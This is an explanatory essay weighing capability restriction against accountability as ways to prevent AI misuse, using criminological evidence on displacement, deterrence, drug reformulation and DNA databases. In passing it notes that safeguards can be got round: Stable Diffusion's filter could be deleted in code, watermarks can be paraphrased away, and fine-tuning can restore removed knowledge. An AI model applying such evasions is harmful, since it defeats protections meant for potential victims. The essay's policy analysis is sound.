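# Preventing AI Misuse: Restricting Capabilities or Holding Users and Developers Accountable

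## Two strategies against misuse and how crime research compares them

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to break into computers, make sexual images of people without their consent or plan an attack. Companies and governments try to prevent it in two broad ways. One is capability restriction, which means stopping people from obtaining the harmful capability by training a model to decline certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who may use it, or not releasing it. The other is accountability, which means letting people use the capability but identifying, sanctioning or charging those who do harm with it. Governments had already faced the same choice over guns and medicines, and criminologists have spent decades measuring what happens when somebody removes an opportunity for crime or raises the odds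 of getting caught.

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a model for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. The user could be an intruder or a security professional whose job is to find the network's weak points. The request is dual-use, meaning that it can serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and it looks the same in either case.

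Under capability restriction, the model declines or a filter blocks the answer. The intruder has to reword the request, find another model or learn the method some other way. The professional is also refused, unless the provider can check who is asking. Under accountability, both get an answer, and the provider records the account, the time and the text. If someone then breaks into the network, investigators can ask for the record, connect it to a person and bring charges. In the United States, unauthorised access to a computer network can carry a sentence of up to ten years in prison. The professional loses only some privacy, but the network's owner has already suffered the break-in by the time anyone is charged.

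Definitions of misuse vary in breadth. Anderljung and Hazell define it as any intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. They admit that "harmful" is a political judgement and keep to cases that most people would recognise as harmful. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds the condition that the user acts against the developer's intent. Only the broader definition covers users of an app like DeepNude, which removed the clothes from people in photographs, because they used it as its makers intended.

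### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell break misuse into three steps, which they call the Misuse Chain. First, a person acquires the necessary capabilities, some of which have nothing to do with AI. For example, someone who has a model's design for a toxin must still get the ingredients and make it. Second, the misuse causes harm, as when a fraudulent email reaches someone who believes it. Third, other people respond by punishing the offender, compensating the victim or changing the rules.

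Refusals, classifiers and tiered access all act on the first step. Developers train a model to refuse requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples. In one common method, described in Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, people score the model's answers for appropriateness and the training favours the answers that score well. This makes dangerous knowledge harder to draw out but doesn't remove it from the model. Some developers also try to keep such knowledge out by deleting documents on, say, weapons development from the training data. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two problems with this. Deleting everything with a possible harmful use would make the model useless for much of medicine, science and security work, and a user can restore missing knowledge by pasting it into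 the conversation or training the model further.

A classifier is a separate program that scans requests or answers and flags or blocks those that appear harmful. Tiered access gives stronger capabilities only to users whose identity or purpose the provider has checked, so the security professional would have access but a stranger would not. Developers usually combine these measures because each one misses some misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, and that some outcomes may call for several layers of defence.

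Accountability mostly operates at the third step but depends on preparations at the first. Logging means recording who asked a system for what, so that someone can check later. Attribution means linking an act or an output to the person, account or tool that produced it. A provider might match a suspicious text against a database of its model's past outputs, or build in a watermark, a statistical pattern in the wording that software can detect but readers don't notice. Paraphrasing the text with a second model may remove the watermark. Anderljung and Hazell say that such measures "amend" the misuse, meaning that the act still goes ahead but in a form that makes the later response easier.

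The response to misuse can be a warning, a ban, a prosecution or a lawsuit. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, may fall on the user, the developer or a platform, so a company has a reason to spend money on safeguards even when someone else commits the misuse.

Nearly all of this assumes a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, where the provider can filter content, log activity and ban users. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run or alter it without the developer seeing. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, a user could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

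Anderljung and Hazell generally favour the later steps. A filter that reads one request has very little information. Someone who examines the case afterwards knows what the model produced and what the user did with it, and so is less likely to punish innocent people. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict capabilities where later measures are too weak, where the harm is very large, or where a restriction can prevent misuse without hindering ordinary use. They call the balance between preventing misuse and preserving ordinary use the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

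Anderljung and Hazell recommend different strategies for chemical weapons and targeted scam emails. In 2021 two researchers altered a drug-discovery program so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours, on a six-year-old laptop, it had listed more than 40,000 molecules, some predicted to be more lethal than known nerve agents. People can do little to reduce the harm from a chemical attack once it is under way, so Anderljung and Hazell want such models behind an interface that withholds the most dangerous outputs from anyone without approval. Targeted scam emails look like marketing emails, and a filter that blocked them would block marketing too, so they prefer logging suspicious patterns and investigating the accounts behind them.

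### Situational crime prevention

Criminologists have long worked on that first step as situational crime prevention, which means reducing crime by changing the immediate opportunity for it instead of the offender's character. A steering lock, for example, makes a car harder to steal but does nothing about the reasons people steal cars.

The theory behind the practice treats offending as a choice. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, start from a person who already wants to commit the crime and who weighs the effort, the risk and the reward. They do not pretend that this fits everyone. They call it a "good-enough" theory, meant to guide practical measures, and they concede that it has little to say about where criminal motives come from. Their paper answers a critic, Richard Wortley, who had argued that situations can also create the wish to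 offend, through crowding, say, or pressure from friends. Cornish and Clarke thought this true of fewer crimes than Wortley did, but they made room for it. They extended an earlier list of 16 preventive techniques to 25 and arranged them under five levers:

- increase the effort, as steering locks and restrictions on selling spray paint to juveniles do;
- increase the risk, with burglar alarms or street lighting;
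- reduce the reward, for instance with tags that spill ink on stolen clothes;
- reduce provocations, by separating rival football fans;
- remove excuses, by posting clear rules.

AI safeguards fit this scheme fairly well. Refusals and classifiers increase the effort of getting a harmful answer. A platform that quickly deletes a fake image reduces the reward for making it, and terms of use that state what the provider forbids remove an excuse. Logging increases the risk of being caught. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, a one-page chart of the scheme, lists reducing anonymity (for example, with taxi driver IDs) and strengthening formal surveillance (for example, with red light cameras) among the techniques for increasing risk. It lists controlling tools and weapons under effort.

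A criminologist would therefore classify refusals and logs under the same approach, so the two strategies overlap in theory. Tiered access combines them in practice, because the check that rejects some applicants also records everyone it admits. The strategies still differ, because a refusal can stop someone who has never heard of it, while a log on its own prevents misuse only if the person expects somebody to read it.

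The type of offender also matters. Cornish and Clarke describe three rough types. The "predatory" offender arrives ready to commit the crime and weighs only effort, risk and reward. The "mundane" offender has scruples, and a clear rule or the removal of an excuse may be enough to stop them. The "provoked" offender would not have acted without some pressure in the situation. Cornish and Clarke design for the predatory offender by default, because they think this type accounts for most serious and repeated crime. They also warn that a gentle measure may only prompt a motivated offender to move on.

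### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

The usual objection to restricting opportunities is that offenders will respond by changing the place, time, target, method or type of crime, which criminologists call displacement. An intruder blocked by one model could attack a weaker network (target), use a different model or an ordinary hacking tool (method), or take up fraud (type of crime). The intruder could also wait until the provider relaxes its filters (time) or connect from another country if the provider blocks theirs (place).

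Crime can instead fall beyond the places or targets that a measure covered, an effect called diffusion of benefits. Offenders who hear of a crackdown may overestimate how far it reaches, or decide that the whole district is no longer worth the effort.

To find out which has happened, a researcher needs counts of crime before and after the measure in three areas: the target area, a neighbouring area into which crime might move, and a control area, similar but far enough away to be unaffected. The control area shows what would probably have happened anyway. With T, N and C for the number of crimes in the target, neighbouring and control areas, the net number of crimes prevented is

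(T before × C after ÷ C before − T after) + (N before × C after ÷ C before − N after).

Suppose burglaries in the control area fall from 400 to 360, a drop of 10 per cent, while those in the target area fall from 200 to 120. Without the measure, we would expect the target area to see the same 10 per cent drop, to 180, so the measure prevented 60 burglaries. In the neighbouring area, burglaries rise from 100 to 110, when we would expect 90. Those 20 extra burglaries look like displacement, and the net gain is 40. If burglaries there had fallen to 80 instead, diffusion would have added 10 to the 60 prevented, for a net gain of 70.

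*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) is the main review of such studies. It covers 102 evaluations of situational measures, chosen from more than 200 because they allowed some check for displacement or diffusion. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each of the 574 observations in these evaluations was consistent with either effect. They found displacement in 26 per cent of the observations and diffusion in 27 per cent. Only 13 studies had data good enough to estimate a net effect. In those, when crime did move to other places, less tended to move than was prevented. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down 572 of the observations by type.

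| What might change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The near-tie between displacement and diffusion in the bottom row comes entirely from the first row, which covers place. Without the observations about place, 300 remain, with displacement in 84 (28 per cent) and diffusion in 52 (17 per cent). Criminologists often cite the bottom row as proof that crime does not simply move nearby, and that seems right for physical places. But switching from one AI model to another is a change of method, which researchers checked only 49 times.

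The data have other weaknesses. Many of the studies had designs too weak to support confident conclusions, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* acknowledges, and a few reported on displacement without showing any data. Evaluators mostly checked the streets next to the target area for a short time, so they would have missed offenders who travelled further or took a year to adapt. Some offenders also switch to crimes that are hard to observe. *The Evidence on Displacement* mentions internet fraud and warns that true displacement may be higher than measured.

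According to that guide, displacement is more likely when offenders are strongly motivated, are familiar with the alternatives, and have other opportunities close by. If the local supermarket installs cameras, a casual shoplifter will not cross town to steal elsewhere. When police and street closures disrupted a prostitution market in London, many of the women gave up the trade, which had mainly been an easy way to earn money. After Sweden tightened identity checks on cheques, there was no sign that offenders had turned to other crimes.

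Distance gives much less protection when the alternative is another website. The research organisation FAR.AI found in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that some companies' safeguards are hardened while others are quick and cheap to defeat, and concluded that people whom one model stops could shop around for another. Motivation still varies, and some users who meet a refusal will presumably give up, as the shoplifter does. But the finding that displacement is the exception comes from settings where moving takes time and puts the offender on unfamiliar ground, so it may not apply to AI models. The net effect is also harder to measure, because the "neighbouring area" is every other model the person could have used and each provider sees only its own users.

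### Deterrence

Accountability draws on the theory of deterrence, in which people refrain from an act because they expect to be caught and punished. Since the eighteenth century, theorists have divided deterrence into the certainty, severity and speed of punishment. Speed is the least studied, partly because it is hard to measure and partly because its effect is unclear even in theory, since someone facing prison may prefer to serve the sentence sooner.

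The criminologist Daniel Nagin has reviewed the evidence on the other two several times, and concludes in *Deterrence* that the chance of apprehension deters far more than the severity of the punishment. Young people in Florida face much harsher courts once they turn 18, but a careful study of individual records found no detectable drop in offending at that age. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect, with arrest rates about 20 per cent lower among people who already had two strikes, but the cost of the extra prison years probably exceeded the benefit. Police presence has a better record. In a randomised experiment that roughly doubled patrols at the worst street corners, calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent.

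The certainty of punishment is a product of conditional probabilities, because someone has to detect the offence, identify the offender, bring a charge and win a conviction. Suppose that victims or providers detect half of all break-ins committed with a model's help, investigators identify the culprit in 40 per cent of those, prosecutors charge 30 per cent of the culprits identified, and courts convict 80 per cent of the people charged. The chance of conviction is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.048, or just under 5 per cent. A log that lets investigators identify 80 per cent of culprits instead of 40 would double that chance to 9.6 per cent, while doubling the maximum sentence would leave it unchanged.

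Doubling the share of culprits whom prosecutors charge would produce the same 9.6 per cent, but it might not deter as well. Nearly all the evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime concerns apprehension, and Nagin sees no reason why equal improvements at different stages should have equal effects. A person can lose friends, standing and a job through arrest alone, whatever the court decides later.

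Nagin, Solow and Lum (2015), in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, put deterrence and opportunity into one model. An offender takes an opportunity if

G − pₐ × pₛ × S − C > K.

G is the expected gain, pₐ is the probability of apprehension, and pₛ is the probability of punishment after apprehension. S is the total cost of that punishment, including the social cost, C is every other cost, and K is the minimum profit that makes the crime worthwhile. Capability restriction acts on C, since the work of getting past a refusal would count towards it. Accountability acts on the middle term, the product of pₐ, pₛ and S, so a severe sentence adds almost nothing when pₐ is close to zero.

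The same paper distinguishes between police as sentinels, who prevent crime by being visibly present, and as apprehension agents, who pursue offenders after a crime. Most of the evidence that policing deters crime concerns the sentinel role. Studies of faster response to emergency calls found no increase in apprehensions, and better investigation has probably not made much difference either. When the German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud rose much less. These findings are a problem for accountability in AI, because searching a provider's logs after a break-in is the work of an apprehension agent, and hacking has more in common with fraud than with street robbery.

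Deterrence also depends on the risk people perceive. Pickett and Roche (2016), in *Arrested Development*, argue that deterrence theory needs a link between the actual risk of punishment and people's beliefs about it, and that studies looking for this link did not find it. If they are right, a police force or an AI provider could catch twice as many offenders without deterring more people. Kleck (2016), in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, agrees that deterrence researchers have taken the link for granted. Nagin (2016), in *What We've Got Here Is Failure to Communicate*, replies that people's estimates can be systematically wrong and still have some basis in reality.

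Nagin's point is logically sound, since a person can misjudge a risk badly and still notice when it rises. But it does not supply the missing evidence, and even perceived risk seems to explain only a little of what people do. The research firm NSI reports in a 2024 review of perceptual deterrence that deterrence often works but usually has weak effects. In one study of drug laws cited in the review, differences in perceived risk accounted for about five per cent of the variation.

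AI providers therefore face a tradeoff in deciding whether to disclose their monitoring. Anderljung and Hazell observe that monitoring often catches more people when its details, and sometimes its existence, stay private, just as drivers slow down only for the speed cameras they know about. But monitoring cannot deter people who do not know it exists.

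## Removing the means: household gas, painkillers and cold medicine

Removing a means of causing harm can work regardless of how people perceive risk, but they can still look for another. The results have varied in three cases outside AI. Suicides in England and Wales fell for more than a decade as household gas stopped being poisonous. When an American drug company made its painkiller harder to abuse, many users switched to heroin. US controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine caused a severe shortage, but the market had largely recovered within eighteen months.

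### Household gas and suicide in Britain

Ronald Clarke, who helped draw up the list of 25 preventive techniques, began studying suicide in the mid-1980s because displacement is hard to observe in crime. A car thief who takes up mugging appears in a different set of statistics, if at all, while death records count suicides by every method. Clarke also reasoned, as Lester explains in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, that most crime has weaker motives behind it than suicide does. If even suicidal people often don't switch when one method disappears, offenders should be less likely to switch.

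In 1955 the gas piped into British homes contained 13 per cent carbon monoxide, which is poisonous. By 1975 it contained none, according to *A Brief Analysis of Suicide Methods and Trends in Virginia*, and households could still cook and heat with gas. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide was rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40 per cent of the deaths in 1963 and almost none in 1975. The total fell by 2,021, nearly as many as the roughly 2,290 gas deaths in 1963, and Clarke and Mayhew concluded that removing this method had not led people to switch to others.

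That conclusion depends partly on the choice of years. Lester gives figures from the same study for a longer period, 1958 to 1977, in which gas suicides fell from 2,637 to 8 but suicides by all other methods rose from 2,661 to 3,936. If all 1,275 additional deaths resulted from people switching methods, displacement offset nearly half of the fall in gas suicides. Population growth explains only part of the rise. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, puts the rate of suicide by other methods 28 per cent higher after the change.

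Other methods might have become more common even if gas had stayed poisonous. Kreitman and Platt's *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* found a correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match) between unemployment and suicide by means other than gas from 1955 to 1980. Series that rise over the same decades tend to correlate, so this is only weak evidence that unemployment was the cause, but it is a reason not to count the whole rise in other methods as displacement.

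The evidence that gas was responsible for the fall comes mainly from timing. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) separated the deaths between 1960 and 1971 by age and sex, for England and Wales and for Scotland. In every group, gas suicides declined in step with the carbon monoxide content of the gas. Kreitman judged that neither better psychiatric services nor the work of voluntary agencies could explain the pattern. The reverse pattern in the inter-war years supports this. *Suicide epidemics* reports that as gas suicides became more common between 1919 and 1935, the total suicide rate among men in England and Wales rose by 29 per cent, while the rate by other methods fell by only 4 per cent.

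Scotland's gas suicides fell from 4.21 to 0.21 per 100,000 people between 1962 and 1975, but its overall suicide rate fell only from 9.10 to 8.16. In a second paper, *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), Clarke and Mayhew argued that suicide by other methods was already rising in Scotland and the Netherlands for separate reasons, which hid the benefit. Lester agrees about Scotland, but his analysis of the Dutch figures found signs that people had switched to other methods. Crombie, in *Suicide in England and Wales and in Scotland*, traced the divergence between the Scottish rate and that of England and Wales to people over 45, and found that differences in gas suicide did not account for it. Something else was probably also lowering suicide in England and Wales, so the change in gas may not explain the entire fall there.

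Results from other countries suggest that some switching is normal. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of systematic reviews, describes one review in which gas suicides fell wherever researchers could measure the change. Suicides by other methods rose in eight countries, fell in two and did not change in three. Clarke and Mayhew's claim that people did not switch methods therefore looks too strong, but in England and Wales clearly fewer people switched than did not.

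### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996, is a painkiller that releases a large dose of the opioid oxycodone over twelve hours. People who misused it often crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original pill and replaced it with one much harder to crush or dissolve. The change had little effect on legitimate users, who got the same pain relief as before when they swallowed the pill whole. The share of Americans who reported misusing OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014.

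Over the same four years, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. The coincidence does not prove that the new pill was responsible, because states were also cracking down on careless prescribing. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, therefore compared states with each other. Between 2004 and 2009, the rate of OxyContin misuse ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common. Their basic equation is

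Yₛₜ = αₛ + γₜ + δₜ × Oₛ + εₛₜ.

Y is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state s and year t. α captures permanent differences between states, γ captures nationwide changes in each year, and ε is the unexplained remainder. O is the state's misuse rate before the new pill. The coefficient of interest, δ, measures how many more heroin deaths per 100,000 people went with each extra percentage point of earlier misuse, compared with 2009.

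Before the change, δ was close to zero, so states with high and low misuse had followed similar trends. It then rose sharply. For each additional percentage point of misuse a state had before the change, misuse had fallen by a further 0.8 points by 2013, and heroin deaths had risen by a further 2.5 per 100,000. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 3.1 additional heroin deaths per 100,000 for each percentage point of misuse that the new pill removed.

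Alpert and colleagues estimated the national effect by modelling a state with no OxyContin misuse for the reformulation to displace. They estimate that heroin deaths would have risen by 21 per cent between 2010 and 2013 without the reformulation, compared with the actual rise of 101 per cent. They therefore attribute as much as 80 per cent of the growth to the reformulation. Every state had some misuse, so this figure extrapolates beyond the data. The finding that heroin deaths rose most in the most exposed states is more secure, because it held when they left out Florida or controlled for other drug policies, and misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the same rise.

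Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, relied mainly on timing. They tested every date from 2009 to 2011 as a possible turning point, fitting one curve to the data before it and another to the data after it, and kept the date at which the change in trend was clearest. That date was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions, the month the new pill was released, and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks showed a significant downward turn in the third quarter of 2010, which makes a general change in prescribing a less likely explanation.

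Neither study found that the reformulation reduced total deaths in the first few years. Evans and colleagues conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented, but their test only failed to rule out one-for-one replacement, which is a weaker result. Alpert and colleagues' estimates for all overdoses are also imprecise. Both studies' data are consistent with a modest benefit or harm.

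OxyContin users also switched to Opana ER, another company's slow-release opioid painkiller that was easy to tamper with. In *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, Graham, de New and colleagues (2023) found that use of Opana ER roughly doubled in the eighteen months after OxyContin was reformulated, making up for about 41 per cent of the decline in OxyContin. Opana ER's maker reformulated it in February 2012, and another wave of heroin deaths followed in the states where its use had been highest. Graham and colleagues estimate that removing Opana ER as a substitute in 2010 would have cut the growth in heroin deaths by as much as a third in states with the same earlier use of OxyContin.

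Evans and colleagues thought that the benefits might appear later, as fewer people became addicted, but they roughly estimated that this would prevent only 120 deaths a year. In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2020) extended the comparison between states to 2017. The states most exposed to the new pill later had larger increases in deaths involving cocaine and fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times stronger than heroin. They conclude that the reformulation helped the illegal market grow and raised the overall overdose rate.

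Some researchers blame a different restriction, the cut in prescription opioid shipments. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* (Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studied West Virginia, where most of the opioid tablets that manufacturers shipped were generic oxycodone or hydrocodone, not OxyContin. Total shipments there peaked in the third quarter of 2011, a year after the new pill was introduced, and the rise in heroin and fentanyl deaths fitted the later date better. Florida also closed many of its "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids to visitors from across the eastern states. Evans and colleagues calculate that the closures explain at most a quarter of the increase in heroin deaths in the states that relied on those clinics, and heroin deaths rose 3.5-fold even in states that did not.

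A slightly better statistical fit in one state, West Virginia, does not outweigh the national evidence. Even if Lundstrom and colleagues are right, the cause would still be a shrinking supply of prescription opioids. A different restriction would be responsible, but people would still have moved to something more dangerous.

### Methamphetamine and its ingredients

Illegal producers make methamphetamine from chemicals called precursors, some of which are ingredients in cold medicine. In mid-1995, a US government operation disrupted the supply of precursors while use of the drug was growing. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, tracked the drug's price and purity, hospital records and arrests through the shortage.

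| Measure | Change during the shortage | Return towards earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | 90% to 20% | About 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Down 50% | About 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Down 35% | About 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50% | About 18 months |

The shock was large and separate records agree, which makes this persuasive evidence that cutting the supply of methamphetamine worked for a while. If people had lost interest in the drug, its price should have fallen, but it tripled. Less policing could explain a fall in arrests, but not why fewer people went to hospital or why use fell by 55 per cent among people the police arrested.

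The operation briefly improved health. Supporters of drug enforcement usually hope it will also reduce crime, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially, even though far fewer people were using the drug.

Producers seem to have recovered by changing their ingredients. In a review of the research on methamphetamine, Alpert and colleagues say controls on particular precursors affected prices only in the short term because producers could switch to chemicals the law did not yet cover.

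States later restricted over-the-counter medicines that contained precursors, which burdened people with colds. Because these laws took effect at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective*, could compare states with and without them. The number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36 per cent, but they found no evidence of wider change. Closing small laboratories may still have spared neighbours some fires and fumes, but it didn't make the drug scarce. In August 2025 a public health researcher told the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) that illegal methamphetamine in the United States was more than 90 per cent pure, about as pure as before the 1995 shortage.

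### Substitutes, motives and suppliers

The best evidence that close substitutes matter comes from the OxyContin case, because the same restriction applied in states with different conditions. Evans and colleagues divided states by how much oxycodone they had used before 2010 and by how many heroin deaths they had, a rough measure of how easily people could buy heroin. After the new pill arrived, growth in combined opioid and heroin deaths slowed in states with high oxycodone use and little heroin, but not in states with plenty of both. Substitution between legal pills also varied by state. Opana ER replaced nearly all of the lost OxyContin in Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan, but only about 3 per cent in New Hampshire, Maine and Hawaii.

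Household gas had substitutes too, but many people evidently did not see them as equivalent. Clarke and Mayhew suggest that a person turns to suicide only when a method is available that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant. Switching was more common where a similar method was available. In the United States, household gas became safer in the 1950s as car ownership spread, and Lester found that men may have switched to car exhaust, although women apparently did not.

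Purdue changed only one product on the market. An AI company that tightens its filters alone is in much the same position, since users can turn to a rival's model or download an open-weight one. Alpert and colleagues suggest that restricting a drug together with its substitutes could work better than restricting one product.

Motives also differ in how long they last. According to *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, suicidal crises are usually short, and someone who gets through one with help may never have another. A delay of a few hours can therefore save a life. An addict's craving returns every day, so a user who can't get one drug has time and a strong reason to find another. Among people in treatment for OxyContin abuse, about a third said they had switched drugs in response to the new pill, and about 70 per cent of those had switched to heroin.

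The gas case therefore gives reason to hope that restricting AI would prevent mainly impulsive misuse, such as when a teenager suddenly wants to humiliate a classmate. The motive in the gas case was strong but often brief, so the case doesn't show that removing a means always stops people with a strong motive.

Heroin dealers gained from the loss of OxyContin, whereas no business stood to gain by selling suicidal people a replacement for poisonous gas. By 2010 Mexican groups were already delivering heroin ordered by phone to American suburbs and rural areas. The price of a pure gram fell from more than $3,000 in 1981 to less than $500 by 2012. Midgette and Reuter (2024) observe that synthetic drugs are especially hard to control, partly because producers can choose from so many substitute precursors.

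Supply can still contract in a market like this. The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* compares the methamphetamine shortage with Australia's "heroin drought", in which geography helped police cut imports far more effectively than the United States had managed. At a methadone clinic in Chicago, the concentration of fentanyl in new patients' urine fell each year between 2023 and 2025. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* describes this as consistent with a national supply shock. Overdose deaths were also falling at the time. According to *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, researchers do not yet understand what causes such changes. Possible causes include law enforcement and shifts within the criminal organisations.

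## Identifying offenders afterwards: DNA databases, gun records and printer marks

If the means of misuse remain available, preventing misuse depends on identifying who was responsible. The chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, so getting better at identifying offenders should reduce crime even if the courts become no harsher. In 2005, Denmark began taking DNA from a much larger share of the people it charged, and reoffending fell sharply. Maryland collected a fired cartridge case from every new handgun for fifteen years, with very little benefit. Many colour laser printers add a hidden serial number to every page, but it is unclear whether this has deterred anyone.

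### Denmark's DNA database

Denmark's DNA database dates from 2000. It has one part for profiles of people and another for profiles from crime scenes, so a match can give the police a suspect they would never otherwise have considered. At first the police could add only people suspected of the most serious crimes, such as murder, rape and robbery, and only when the investigation depended on DNA. From May 2005 they could sample anyone charged with an offence with a maximum sentence of eighteen months or more, including burglary and simple assault. The share of people charged who were added to the database rose from 4 per cent in May to almost 40 per cent in October.

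In *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø compared men charged before the reform with men charged after it. Comparing people inside the database with people outside it would have been misleading, because the police had sampled the more serious offenders first. The study used 66,911 charges against 38,674 men aged 18 to 30, from two years on either side of the reform. It left out the summer of 2005, when police were on holiday and the sampling kits arrived late. Men charged that spring and that autumn had similar backgrounds, and their histories predicted similar rates of reoffending, but those charged in autumn were far more likely to have given a sample.

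Most of the second group had not given one, however, so the difference between the groups understates what a sample does to the person who gives it. The correction is a division:

effect of sampling = change in reconviction ÷ change in share sampled.

The study's estimates imply that reconviction within a year fell by about 2.3 percentage points across everyone charged after the reform, while the share sampled rose by 35 points. Dividing 2.3 by 0.35 gives a fall of about 6.5 points for each man sampled. Before the reform 15.3 per cent were reconvicted within a year, so this is a drop of 42 per cent.

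The method fails if something else changed reoffending at the same time as the reform. Anker and colleagues tested for this by repeating the analysis as if the reform had happened in other years, and found no effect in any of them. Reoffending also fell most among men charged with the types of crime for which police took DNA samples from the most people. Reported crime in Denmark fell by about 5 per cent after the reform, which makes it less likely that offenders had just become better at avoiding detection.

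The 42 per cent figure covers only the first year, and the effect appears smaller over a longer period. After three years, the share of sampled men with a new conviction was 4.7 percentage points lower, against a starting rate of 37.5 per cent, and that estimate is only marginally significant. Part of the decline in the effect is an artefact, because men who initially escaped sampling and then reoffended were often sampled the next time. But some sampled men may only have delayed their next crime.

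### How strongly crime responds to detection

Conviction records show only the crimes that police solve. A DNA database helps police solve more crimes, so it can raise convictions even while it reduces crime. Anker and colleagues separated the two effects by how soon after the crime police brought a charge. The laboratory could take four weeks to process a sample, so a charge within three weeks almost certainly did not come from a database match. Convictions from these quick charges fell by 43 per cent in the first year, a fall that must be due to deterrence. Convictions from slower charges hardly changed, as expected if less crime and better detection roughly cancelled out.

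From that difference they estimated that over three years each sampled man committed 0.523 fewer crimes than the 1.633 he would otherwise have committed. The police also solved an extra 0.077 crimes per man, on top of the 39.9 per cent they would have solved anyway. The percentage change in crime divided by the percentage change in the chance of detection, which economists call an elasticity, is then

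(−0.523 ÷ 1.633) ÷ (0.077 ÷ 1.633 ÷ 0.399) = −32% ÷ 11.8% = −2.7.

If the chance of detection rises by one per cent of its current level, from 39.9 to 40.3 in every hundred crimes, crime falls by 2.7 per cent, which is a large response. Estimates of the reduction in crime from hiring one per cent more police range from 0.1 to 2 per cent, but a smaller effect is to be expected because one per cent more officers probably raises the chance of detection by less than one per cent.

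The figure assumes that crimes solved quickly and slowly respond equally to the database. If the responses differed by 20 per cent, the elasticity would be −2.4 or −2.9, a small change. The men's beliefs about their risk matter more. Anker and colleagues point out that people may overestimate what DNA can do, perhaps because of television. If the sampled men thought their risk had risen by 30 per cent when it had risen by 12, their elasticity with respect to perceived risk would be only about −1, and the effect might shrink as they learned the truth.

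Still, the Danish men knew that something had changed because they had just given a DNA sample, whereas researchers have struggled to show that people notice when the police become more effective. The men's awareness may be why the effect was so large, and it is a reason not to expect the same from a database whose members don't know they are in it.

Reconviction within a year fell proportionally more among men facing their first charge (71 per cent) than among the rest (30 per cent). Sampled men aged 24 to 30 also spent about four months longer in work over the next four years. The results don't extend to the whole population, since everyone in the study had already faced a charge.

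### DNA databases in the United States

American states began building DNA databases in 1988 and gradually widened the list of people who had to give samples. Doleac (2016), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, compared people who left prison just before and just after these changes in seven states. The requirement to give a sample reduced the chance of a new conviction within five years by 17 per cent for serious violent offenders and by 6 per cent for serious property offenders, though the second result is statistically weak. Both figures probably understate the deterrent effect, because some people required to give a sample may never have done so, and any extra convictions from DNA matches would have hidden part of the fall in offending.

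An earlier draft under the same title, Doleac (2012), reported the opposite for violent offenders, finding that those with a DNA profile were more likely to return to prison. At the time, Doleac attributed this to the police catching more of them, which outweighed the deterrence. The reversal shows how hard it is to infer deterrence from convictions alone, and is a good reason to give more weight to the Danish study, which measured detection separately.

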